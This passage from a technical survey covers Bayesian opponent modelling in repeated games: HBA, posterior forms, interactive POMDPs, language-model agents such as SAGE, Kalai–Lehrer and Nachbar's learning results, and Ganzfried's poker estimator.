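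The formula gives the possible loss from such a test defection, or probe. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation earns 30 points against either remaining candidate. The learner could instead defect once, cooperate in the next round while it watches the reaction, and then play a best response. This earns 48.2 points against an unconditional cooperator and 29.3 against tit-for-tat. Compared with permanent cooperation, the probe gains 18.2 points in the first case and loses 0.7 in the second, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of unconditional cooperation is above about 4%.

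Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that HBA needs no separate rule for exploration, because the plan already includes the value of what the learner will find out. This requires the weights Pr(*k* | *H*) to be updated along each imagined future, as they are above. In the version of the formula that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy print, the weights stay at their current values throughout the search. If unconditional cooperation has a probability of 10%, the probe is worth 31.2 when the weights are updated, so the learner defects. With fixed weights the probe appears to be worth only 29.6, and the learner cooperates forever without finding out which partner it has.

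Planning this way takes a lot of computation. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so looking ten rounds ahead means examining about a million histories. The Derived Belief Strategy avoided this computation because its model depended only on the previous round. HBA's beliefs depend on the whole history, and its candidate policies may too, so practical versions look only a few rounds ahead or sample possible futures. Albrecht and colleagues note that deliberate exploration can become useful again when the search is too short to show what the agent would gain from a probe.

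### Allowing for misread actions

With deterministic candidates, a single misreading can leave the posterior undefined. If a tit-for-tat partner cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 but the learner misreads the second move as a defection, every candidate is ruled out. The cooperation in round 1 rules out unconditional defection, and the other two candidates assign probability zero to a defection in round 2. Every likelihood is then zero, so computing the posterior means dividing zero by zero.

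A learner that knows its misreading rate can put it into the likelihood. With two actions, the probability of recording action *a* under candidate *k* is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_k(a \mid H) + \varepsilon\,\big(1 - \pi_k(a \mid H)\big)$$

With ε = 0.1, a recorded cooperation after the learner has cooperated has probability 0.9 under both unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat, and 0.1 under unconditional defection. Each such record multiplies the odds against unconditional defection by nine but leaves the relative odds of the other two policies unchanged. If those two start at even odds and the learner defects once as a probe, a recorded defection in response makes the odds 9 to 1 for tit-for-tat, while a recorded cooperation makes them 9 to 1 for unconditional cooperation. If the learner instead starts with 10% on unconditional cooperation and 90% on tit-for-tat, a recorded cooperation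 only brings the two to even odds, and the learner needs another probe.

The average evidence from one probe is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \ln \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats.

| Misreading rate | Odds from one recorded reaction | Average evidence per probe (nats) | Probes for 4.6 nats on average |
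|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 1.76 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.08 | 57 |

If the misreading rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the learner thus needs about five times as many probes. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that cooperates between probes loses one point per probe before discounting, because it earns 5 and 0 in two rounds instead of 3 and 3. A learner that probes in consecutive rounds loses almost twice as much per probe, because it spends most of the test in mutual defection.

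Some programs avoid zeros by raising any probability below a tiny floor, such as 10⁻¹², to that floor. This prevents candidates from being ruled out completely, but it does not model the noise. Suppose the partner always cooperates, the candidates are an unconditional cooperator and a coin-flipper, and the learner misreads one action in ten. Nine correct readings favour the cooperator by a factor of 512, but the one misreading favours the coin-flipper by a factor of 500 billion. With ε = 0.1 in the likelihood, the correct readings favour the cooperator by a factor of 198 and the misreading favours the coin-flipper by a factor of only 5, so the learner correctly identifies the cooperator.

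The learner can still favour the wrong policy if it underestimates ε. For example, it might assume that ε is 0.1 but misread three of every ten actions by a cooperator. The seven correct readings then favour the cooperator by a factor of 61, but the three errors favour the coin-flipper by a factor of 125, so the ten readings together favour the coin-flipper by about two to one.

The noisy likelihood is this simple because these candidates respond only to the learner's own moves, which the learner knows. If a partner also responds to its own previous move, as win-stay, lose-shift does, the learner must again average over the possible histories.

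### What a probe costs against an unforgiving partner

Grim trigger never forgives a defection. Suppose the learner defects once to test such a partner, cooperates for two rounds to see whether cooperation returns, and then defects in every later round. It earns 12.3 in total, instead of the 30 it would earn by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger react to the test in the same way at first, so the learner can't distinguish them until it has already lost grim trigger's cooperation for good.

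A small probability of grim trigger is enough to make probing unwise. A learner that assigns 10% probability to unconditional cooperation and 90% to tit-for-tat should probe, but not if it moves more than about 7 percentage points from tit-for-tat to grim trigger. A learner whose list of candidates omits unforgiving partners is therefore more likely to run risky experiments.

Albrecht and colleagues use a related pair of candidates to show that a learner can predict correctly without knowing which candidate is true. Both cooperate after the learner cooperates. When the learner defects, the first switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. If the partner switches, the odds become 5 to 1 for the second candidate and never change again, because both candidates now predict defection in every round. The learner then predicts every move correctly, but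 there is still a one in six chance that the first candidate is the true one.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and γ = 0.9, and assuming a partner keeps cooperating until it switches, the best reply differs between the two candidates. Permanent defection earns 31.1 against the milder partner, slightly more than the 30 from cooperation. Against the harsher one, a single defection lowers the total from 30 to 23. A learner that considers the two equally likely should never defect. It will predict every move correctly but stay at even odds forever, and not knowing which partner it faces will lose it at most 1.1 points.

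### Partners that switch between candidates

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the posterior above the product posterior because it multiplies the probabilities of successive actions. They prove that if the partner follows one candidate throughout and every candidate has a positive prior, the learner's predictions of future play become accurate. Their proof extends a theorem of Kalai and Lehrer to games with several states.

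The product form fails when the partner switches between candidates. Suppose one candidate always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner picks one of them at random before each round. Once both actions have occurred, both likelihoods are zero. Allowing for misreadings does not solve the problem. With ε = 0.1, each A multiplies the odds for the first candidate by nine and each B divides them by nine. After 100 rounds, one action will typically lead the other by about ten occurrences, putting the odds at more than three billion to one for a candidate that the partner uses only half the time.

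The sum posterior replaces the product with a sum:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(H_t \mid k) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_k(a_\tau \mid H_{\tau-1})$$

For the switching partner, the sum form counts how often each candidate's action occurred, and the posterior settles on one half for each. But the sum form can fail when the partner does not switch. In another example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, the partner always plays A, and the candidates are "always A" and a coin-flipper. "Always A" gains one point per round and the coin-flipper gains half a point, so the posterior settles on 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the correct 1 and 0. The learner then expects A with probability 5/6, however long it watches. Under the product form, the odds for "always A" double every round and pass 1,000 to 1 after ten rounds.

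Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum form learns the true distribution if average overlap and average stochasticity both tend to zero. Average overlap measures the extent to which several candidates could have produced the same observed actions, and average stochasticity measures how randomly the candidates choose. For "always A" and the coin-flipper, average overlap is 0.75 and average stochasticity is 0.5. When both are zero, only one candidate could have produced each action, so adding up the scores counts how often the partner used each candidate. Learning agents often come to satisfy the stochasticity condition because they usually explore less as they gain experience.

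The published theorem also needs equal priors, because its proof leaves the prior out. Evidence eventually outweighs any positive prior in a product, but not always in a sum. If the partner uses two candidates equally often, their summed scores grow at the same rate, so a learner that starts with 90% on one of them stays near 90% however long it observes.

Misread actions also permanently bias the sum form. If the partner always plays A, the candidates are "always A" and "always B", and the learner misreads one action in ten, the posterior settles at 0.90 for "always A" and 0.10 for "always B". Including the misreading rate ε in the likelihood increases the error, giving 0.82 and 0.18, because each candidate now assigns some probability to both actions. The product form with the same correction converges to "always A".

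With several partners, their types may depend on each other. Suppose that two partners each play A or B, and that in every round they play different actions, with each arrangement equally likely. The product and sum posteriors treat partners separately. The sum posterior learns that each partner plays A half the time and so gives all four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the two that never occur. The correlated posterior instead scores whole combinations of candidates:

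$$\Pr(k_1, \dots, k_n \mid H_t) \;\propto\; P(k_1, \dots, k_n) \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_{k_j}(a_{j,\tau} \mid H_{\tau-1})$$

The correlated form assigns probability one half to each of the two arrangements that occur and zero to the others. It learns the true distribution under the same conditions as the sum form, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners. For five partners with ten candidates each, the sum form keeps 50 scores and the correlated form keeps 100,000.

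The product form is better if the modeller expects the partner to keep to one policy, because it can handle candidate policies that randomize and, with the right ε, misread actions. The sum and correlated forms suit partners that keep switching between distinct, nearly deterministic policies. None of the three reacts quickly to a single lasting change. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 is choosing between "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the partner cooperates for 50 rounds and then switches permanently to defection. Under either the product or the sum form, the learner needs 50 more rounds to return to even odds.

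### Why the starting beliefs can matter for thousands of rounds

When the candidate set includes the other agent's true policy, the product posterior often identifies it quickly. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 two-player games with two actions per player, using ten candidate policies that always included the true one. HBA often identified the true policy after three to five rounds, and usually in under 20.

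The prior still had a significant effect on payoffs long after that. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting it, such as equal weights, extra weight on candidates against which the learner could earn more, and weights designed to minimise the expected loss from a wrong guess. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to them, so the two could settle into a different pattern for the rest of the game. Some of these matches lasted 10,000 rounds against opponents that were modelling HBA.

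Planning further ahead helped the learner recover from a bad start only if it looked far enough ahead to find a way to steer the other player out of the pattern. Looking somewhat further ahead, but not far enough, sometimes increased the effect of the prior. These results come from small games in which the true policy was always a candidate, so they separate the effect of early behaviour from that of a poor list of candidates.

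### Candidates that hold beliefs of their own

A well-informed partner's actions depend on its beliefs, which the learner cannot see. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) address this in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard description of planning by an agent that cannot see the state directly. In their interactive POMDP, the learner keeps beliefs about pairs (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the physical state and *m* is a model of the other agent. A model can be a simple rule, such as fictitious play, or a complete agent with its own beliefs, payoffs and plans.

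After taking action *x* and making observation *o*, the learner updates its beliefs *b* to

$$b'(s', m') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_a \Pr(a \mid m)\; \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, x, a)\; O(o \mid s', x, a)\; \Pr(m' \mid m, x, a, s')$$

For each possible pair, the learner predicts the other agent's action *a* and the next state, then calculates how likely its own observation would have been. The last factor accounts for what the other agent may have observed and how that would have changed its beliefs. If the learner can't see the actions, it infers them from their effects. The factor *O* serves the same purpose as ε in the earlier examples.

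Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, -100 for meeting the tiger, and -1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger growl behind the correct door 85% of the time. It also hears, with 90% accuracy, whether the other agent opens a door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a door chosen at random.

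Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, both listen, and the learner hears a growl on the left. The learner is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. It did not hear what the other agent heard, but it can calculate that the other agent also thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

The creak of a door matters because it suggests that the tiger has moved and that earlier growls are out of date. With one step left, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A learner with no idea what the other agent believes therefore expects it to open each door 10% of the time and to listen otherwise. If the learner hears the right door creak, the chance that the other agent really opened that door is

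$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = 0.67$$

There is still a 30% chance that the other agent only listened.

An ordinary POMDP can treat the other agent as noise that opens each door 10% of the time. In a three-step game, an interactive POMDP does better because it tracks the other agent's beliefs. At the second step, it assigns probability 0.966 to the other agent listening, while the noise model still assigns 0.8. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found no advantage in a one-step game, but the advantage grew as the game became longer.

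The approach requires so much computation because beliefs are nested. The learner has beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, which may concern the learner's beliefs, and so on without end. Exact solutions to the infinite version are not computable in general, so the modeller must stop at some level *l*. With at most *M* models per level, solving the problem means solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. Ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Each POMDP is also hard to solve exactly. Planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the work is likely to grow exponentially, and no algorithm solves every case with an infinite horizon. An agent that stops at level three may also mispredict a partner that reasons to level four.

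HBA needs less computation because it assumes that the learner sees every state and action, and because any reasoning about beliefs happens inside the candidate programs. Its standard form therefore cannot handle the tiger game.

### Language models that write the candidates

All these methods need a list of candidates before play starts. A language model can write one during the game. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that describes another player's possible strategy in ordinary language, for example that the player always picks rock. The language model uses each hypothesis to predict the player's next behaviour, and the agent scores the prediction as *r* = 1 if it is right and *r* = −1 if it is wrong. The hypothesis's value *V* then changes by

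$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Once a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the agent uses it to plan. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that value. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses its latest one. It keeps testing the five best earlier hypotheses and shows them to the language model when asking for a new one.

Because the value is a recent average rather than a probability, one failure cannot permanently eliminate a hypothesis. But one failure always pushes the value below the threshold of 0.7, since even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.4. If the agent misreads a fraction ε of actions, the value of a correct hypothesis averages 1 − 2ε, which is below the threshold once ε passes 0.15. The rule therefore suits games in which the agent sees the others' actions clearly, as it did here.

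Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, without telling it which strategies it would face. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, its rewards were near zero or negative until it had confirmed a hypothesis and high afterwards. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a map, it scored higher than every other method against tit-for-tat partners, partly because it forgave some defections. But a reinforcement learner called OPRE did better on average over all ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE gathered resources more efficiently, since the language-model agent often walked across the map for resources it could have found near its starting point.

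*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed list. Its agent keeps a belief over six styles of play for each game and gives this belief to a language model, along with the equilibrium policy. If similar situations came up earlier in the match, the agent adds hypotheses about what the model may have overlooked in them. The model then chooses the action. Chen and colleagues compared this agent with Hypothetical Minds in two small bluffing games, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, and in Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes. Payoffs are per-game averages against six kinds of opponent. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, so their number indicates how much computation an agent uses.

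| Game | SAGE, payoff | SAGE, payoff lost without the belief | Hypothetical Minds, payoff | SAGE, tokens per game | Hypothetical Minds, tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 4,568 | 81,671 |
| Liar's dice | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 10,837 | 543,649 |
| Goofspiel | 2.74 | 0.97 | 2.84 | 15,868 | 645,656 |

SAGE and Hypothetical Minds earned similar amounts in two of the games, but SAGE used 18 to 50 times fewer tokens. Part of SAGE's advantage in Leduc hold'em comes from the equilibrium policy, since removing it lowered SAGE's earnings by 0.31 a game. The ranking also depends on the opponents, since Hypothetical Minds won by 1.65 a game when the two agents played Leduc hold'em against each other.

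The belief helped most in Goofspiel, where SAGE identified all six styles within ten games. As with fitted models, an error in the belief matters only if it changes the response. In liar's dice, SAGE misidentified two styles, and mistaking a conservative player for a random one lowered its winnings. In Leduc hold'em, it mistook an extremely aggressive player for a moderately aggressive one but still won a great deal, because much the same response works against both.

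SAGE also mixes two posteriors to handle opponents who change style. One is based on the whole history, with a weight of 0.85, and the other on the last ten games, with a weight of 0.15. Chen and colleagues had opponents change style halfway through 40-game matches and compared SAGE with a version that used a plain Bayesian posterior. In Goofspiel, SAGE won 298 points in total and the plain version won 57.

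Only some of that gap can be due to faster adaptation, because SAGE was already ahead by 62 to 11 before the change. The plain version did worse than the same language model with no help, which won 152. In Leduc hold'em the two versions earned almost the same after the change, 19 and 17. In liar's dice SAGE earned 24 and the plain version 10, but playing the equilibrium also earned 24. A window with a weight of 0.15 can by itself raise the belief in a new style to at most 15%, so these results are weak evidence that the window caused SAGE's advantage.

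Hypothetical Minds and SAGE both calculate their scores outside the language model. Another option is to leave the scoring to the model. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats a language model's predictions as those of a Bayesian learner, provided they never assign zero probability to something that could happen.

Experiments suggest that language models follow Bayes' rule more closely early in a game than later. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, told three open-weight models that their opponent was one of two types and used a simple classifier to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity. When the prompt gave each type's action probabilities, the larger models' beliefs favoured the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy was lower, and sometimes close to chance,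 when the models had to work out each type's behaviour from a payoff table. The beliefs at first changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence.

The models also used their beliefs badly. In a related test, Sobotka and colleagues read out each model's estimate of how often the opponent chose each action and calculated the best response to it. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96% of the possible improvement. A separate planner of the kind HBA uses could therefore help these models more than better beliefs would. Newer models may need such a planner less. GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions but fell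 behind again in games with three.

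## When no candidate is right or part of the play is hidden

A learner that weighs a fixed list of candidate policies can become almost certain of one that the other agent is not following. Suppose an opponent plays heads with probability 0.6 each round, and the learner's only two candidates play heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.9 candidate by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 rounds there will be about 20 more heads than tails, so the odds for the 0.9 candidate will be about 10¹⁹ to 1.

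Under the product posterior, belief moves to whichever candidate has the smallest KL divergence from the true policy π. For any two candidates *j* and *k*,

$$\frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{L(H_T \mid j)}{L(H_T \mid k)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_j)$$

The divergence is 0.31 for the 0.9 candidate and 0.75 for the 0.1 candidate, so the odds in favor of the 0.9 candidate grow by a factor of about 1.55 a round. In a game with several situations, the learner's own play affects how often each one occurs, so how the learner plays can determine which of two wrong candidates it ends up favoring.

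Weighting the two candidates 0.625 and 0.375 would give exactly the right probability of heads, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. The product posterior does not settle at these weights, because it is computed as if a single candidate applied throughout. The sum posterior comes closer, settling at 0.58 and 0.42, which predicts heads with probability 0.564.

The false certainty does no harm if the learner only has to guess the next move, because heads is the best guess whether the true probability is 0.6 or 0.9. But suppose the learner can either pass, which scores 0, or bet on heads, which wins 1 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Under the 0.9 candidate, a bet has an expected gain of 0.7 a round, so the learner will keep betting however long the game lasts. At the true probability of 0.6, it loses an average of 0.2 a round.

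### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which Bayesian learners avoid this problem. Two players repeat a game forever and discount future payoffs. Each knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's policy. If each player gives positive probability to the other's actual policy, which Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", both eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

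The result about prediction holds because a learner whose prior gives the true policy probability *w* gives any record of play at least *w* times the probability that the true policy gives it. Over the whole game, the learner's log-likelihood is therefore at most ln(1/*w*) below the true policy's. The expected shortfall in each round is a KL divergence, and these divergences must shrink towards zero because their sum cannot exceed ln(1/*w*). If *w* is one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9 nats. In the example with heads and tails, *w* is zero, so there is no such limit, and the learner loses 0.31 nats in every round.

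This argument does not require the other agent's behavior to stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues point out that it also covers agents that learn, as long as the learner's list of candidates includes the program by which they learn.

Once both players predict accurately, each responds well to what the other actually does. They may still hold false beliefs about situations that never come up, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

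### Two learners that leave each other off the list

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the other agent also chooses a best response to its beliefs. Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, and each considers only two candidates for the other's policy, tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. A gives tit-for-tat a probability of 70% and B gives it 50%. Each expects the other's first move to reveal which candidate it is, so the only difficult choice is in round 1. Cooperating in that round is better if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 59%.

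A therefore cooperates in round 1 and B defects. A concludes that B always defects, and defects in round 2. B concludes that A plays tit-for-tat, and cooperates in round 2 to restore mutual cooperation. An unconditional defector would never cooperate, so A has now ruled out both of its candidates. Each player's best response to its beliefs was a strategy missing from the other's candidates.

Adding the missing policies does not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if A adds B's policy to its list, A's beliefs change, and its best response may change too. B's list may then lack A's new policy, and if B adds it, B's best response may change in the same way.

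Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the difficulty affects a wide range of lists and games. His argument is clearest in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever deterministic policy a player follows, the opposing policy that always makes the winning reply takes 1 from that player in every round, although the player could have averaged zero by flipping a coin. The deterministic policy can therefore be a best response only for a player convinced that it will not face this opposing policy. Nachbar shows that such a player could not learn to predict that policy if it did face it.

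Yet the opposing policy is no more complicated than the one it defeats, since it may differ only in which coin it shows. A list that treats both players alike and includes such trivial variants will contain both policies or neither. So either the players cannot learn to predict every policy on the list, or their best responses lie outside it. Randomising does not help, because if a random policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy it might turn out to follow.

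Nachbar calls a list of policies neutral if it meets conditions of this kind, does not depend on the payoffs, and includes at least one deterministic version of any random policy on it. The list of all policies that depend only on a given number of recent rounds is neutral, and so is the list of all policies that a finite computer program can express. For neutral lists, the conflict arises in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes (a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes), however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it arises in every game where neither has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives.

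In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the other draws its moves from a fixed distribution. But both players choose their moves based on the whole history of play, so each follows a policy that the other has ruled out.

Nachbar's theorem shows that open-minded beliefs are not enough to guarantee that learning succeeds. Nachbar does not claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. No forecaster, whatever its beliefs, can succeed against every opponent. An opponent could play heads whenever the forecast probability of heads is at most one half and tails otherwise, which would make the forecast wrong by at least one half in every round.

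Foster and Young reached a related result in 2001. Albrecht and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, in certain games, players who hold beliefs about each other's behaviour cannot predict correctly while also playing optimally given those beliefs. Matching pennies again suggests why. A player who expects even slightly more heads than tails has one best reply, which an equally good forecaster on the other side would anticipate and beat. Both players can predict accurately only if each shows heads exactly half the time, but a player who expects an even split expects to earn the same from heads or tails, so it has no reason to keep its own choices even.

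Nachbar later extended the impossibility result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), Norman replies that players do not need to be able to learn every policy on the list. To converge to equilibrium, they only need to be able to learn optimal play, and Norman shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The conflict therefore matters most in games where each player gains by being unpredictable.

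Another reply is to construct a set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that set. Earlier researchers did this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult these devices. Meulemans and colleagues instead prove that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This predictor can reason consistently about worlds that contain other agents using the same predictor, and its hypotheses include every computable world.

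Because these agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, they converge approximately to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own choices are related to those of others. Two copies of such an agent could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. The proof applies to idealised agents with unlimited computation. A real program can consider only a short list of candidates, so its designer needs to know how much worse it will play if none of them is right.

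### Testing whether a wrong list is good enough

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy study this for tasks that end successfully when the game reaches a certain state. The learner receives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 before that. They compare an ideal HBA learner, which always has access to the other agents' true policies, with the actual HBA learner, which has only its beliefs over the candidates.

In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner's task is to match the partner's action in one round. The learner has two candidates, one that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time. If the learner initially considers them equally likely, it has an even chance of matching the partner in round 1. If it fails, seeing the partner play left rules out the first candidate, and the second correctly predicts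 right in round 2. The learner therefore always finishes by round 2, even though neither candidate is correct.

If the list instead contains only a candidate that alternates but starts with right, a learner that keeps relying on it chooses the wrong action in every round and never finishes. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call such a list critical. It can lead the learner into a set of states that it never leaves, even though it always expects its next actions to complete the task and some available action could do so.

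They prove four guarantees, each stronger than the one before. The first three also require that the list is not critical:

| What the actual learner achieves | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Some chance of finishing, if the ideal learner has one | It chooses only actions that could really lead to success |
| Certain success, if the ideal learner is certain to succeed | It moves only to states that the ideal learner might also enter next |
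| At least the ideal learner's probability of finishing (without discounting) | It chooses only actions that the ideal learner might choose |
| The same probability of finishing within any given number of rounds | The two processes are bisimilar |

Two processes are bisimilar if one can sort their states into groups so that both processes start in the same group, no group mixes finished and unfinished states, and from any given group both processes have the same probability of moving to any other group. Bisimilar processes have the same chance of having finished by any given round. The proof adds up the probabilities of all paths through the groups, which are the same for both processes. In the left-right example, the actual learner is certain to succeed eventually, but the strongest guarantee fails because the actual learner succeeds in round 1 only half the time, while an ideal learner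 that prefers to finish early always does.

Efficient algorithms can check bisimilarity, but they need the other agent's true policy. A designer can therefore use them before play to test a list of candidate models against particular partners, but a learner facing a stranger can't. The check also concerns finishing a task, a narrower goal than earning the highest payoff.

During play, the learner can test whether a candidate would plausibly have produced the observed actions. Albrecht and colleagues have the learner generate many imaginary records from the candidate's predictions and score them the same way as the real record. If the real score is very unusual among the imaginary ones, the learner rejects the candidate. For one of their scores, the learner divides the candidate's probability for each observed action by its probability for the most likely action at that step, then averages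 the results.

For the candidate that plays heads with probability 0.9, each head scores 1 and each tail scores 0.11. Simulated records of its play over 100 rounds average 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The real opponent averages 0.64, about ten standard deviations lower, so the learner can reject the candidate even though the posterior gives it odds of 10¹⁹ to 1. The same score could never reject a candidate that flips a fair coin, because every action would score 1. Albrecht and colleagues therefore combine several scores. If the learner sometimes misreads actions, it must include the misreading rate in the candidate's predictions, or it will reject correct candidates.

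A learner that has rejected its whole list can try new candidates or switch to a cautious default. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also suggest including a model that learns from the record of play in the original list. In the heads-and-tails example, this candidate could predict each move with the add-one estimate. If it starts at even odds with the 0.9 candidate and the opponent plays six heads in the first ten rounds, the odds become 8 to 1 in its favor. After 12 heads in 20 rounds, they are 134 to 1.

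### Policies that the learner cannot tell apart

An add-one estimate requires the learner to know which situation the other agent was in. That situation includes private cards in poker or private valuations in bargaining, and different policies can produce the same visible record.

Suppose a buyer makes one offer to a seller, whose private valuation of the goods is high or low with equal probability. A selective seller accepts only when its valuation is low, while a random seller ignores the valuation and flips a coin. Both accept half of all offers, so a buyer that never sees the valuation cannot tell them apart. The buyer doesn't need to distinguish them if its payoff depends only on whether the offer succeeds.

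Nguyen and colleagues define this precisely. Let *o* be everything the learner sees in one play of the game, including its own actions and payoff. Several complete histories *z* may fit what it saw. For an opponent policy π, add up their probabilities, leaving out the learner's own choices:

$$f_o(\pi) = \sum_{z \text{ fits } o} p(z)\, y_z(\pi)$$

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of the chance events in *z*, such as the deal of the cards, and *y*_z(π) is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions. Two policies are observationally equivalent if they give the same *f*ₒ for every possible observation. The learner then cannot tell them apart by changing its own behaviour.

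The ambiguity costs nothing because the learner sees its payoff. Write *x*ₒ(σ) for the product of the learner's own action probabilities when it plays policy σ. Its expected payoff is

$$u(\sigma, \pi) = \sum_o u(o)\, x_o(\sigma)\, f_o(\pi)$$

The opponent's policy affects the learner's payoff only through *f*ₒ. Equivalent policies therefore give the learner the same payoff whatever it does, so they have the same best responses. A learner that plays a best response to a model equivalent to the true policy has zero regret, even if the model is wrong about every hidden decision.

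This would fail if the learner did not observe its payoff. Suppose the seller's valuation reflects the quality of a used car, and the buyer never learns that quality. The selective seller then sells only bad cars and the random seller sells a mixture, but the two records still look the same. The buyer would need to learn each car's quality after buying it to know which seller is worth dealing with.

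### Ganzfried's estimator

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) asks whether a learner's model of an opponent with a fixed policy approaches that policy. Programs for these games often draw a small number of candidate policies from a prior before play, then update their probabilities during play. The most successful version, Bayesian best response, responds to the posterior-weighted average of the candidates. Others respond to the most probable candidate or to one drawn at random from the posterior.

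None of these methods is guaranteed to converge to the true policy, even in rock-paper-scissors with every move visible. A weighted average can never reach a policy that lies outside the range of the candidates. Ganzfried also proves that the methods can fail when a mixture of the candidates is exact. In his example the opponent plays each move one third of the time, and the candidates, in the order rock, paper, scissors, are:

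- 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5

The equal mixture of the candidates is the true policy. But the candidate (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is slightly closer to the truth in KL divergence than the others, so its probability tends to 1. On average, its odds against the nearest rival take about 214 rounds to reach 99 to 1.

The learner ends up with a wrong model but loses nothing in this example, because every move earns zero on average against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. The learner also has no regret in Ganzfried's example of an opponent outside the range of the candidates. That opponent plays rock 80% of the time and the candidate the learner settles on plays it 50% of the time, so paper is the best response to both.

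Ganzfried's alternative estimates the whole policy without sampling candidates. The learner does not see folded cards, but it can use the hands that reach a showdown to infer how often the opponent folds each card. In Kuhn poker, the deck has a king, a queen and a jack, and each player receives one card. Suppose the learner bets whenever it holds the king. The opponent then has the queen or the jack with equal probability. If 40% of these hands end with the opponent calling and showing the queen, the opponent calls with the queen 80% of the time and folds it 20%.

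The estimator works with sequence weights. The weight *y*ᵣ of a sequence *r* is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's own actions along it, and the weights of all the ways to continue a sequence at a given decision must add up to the weight of the sequence itself. Within these constraints, the learner maximises

$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1) \log y_r + \sum_t \log \Big( \sum_{r \text{ fits } o_t} q_r\, y_r \Big)$$

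The first sum comes from a prior and, like add-one smoothing, keeps the weights away from zero. The second is the log-likelihood of what the learner saw, where *q*ᵣ is the probability of the hidden cards in *r* relative to the other possibilities. The probability of each observation is a weighted sum of the *y*ᵣ, so the objective is concave if every αᵣ is at least 1, and any local maximum is also a global maximum. If the objective were written in terms of separate action probabilities, it would contain products of them and could lose this property.

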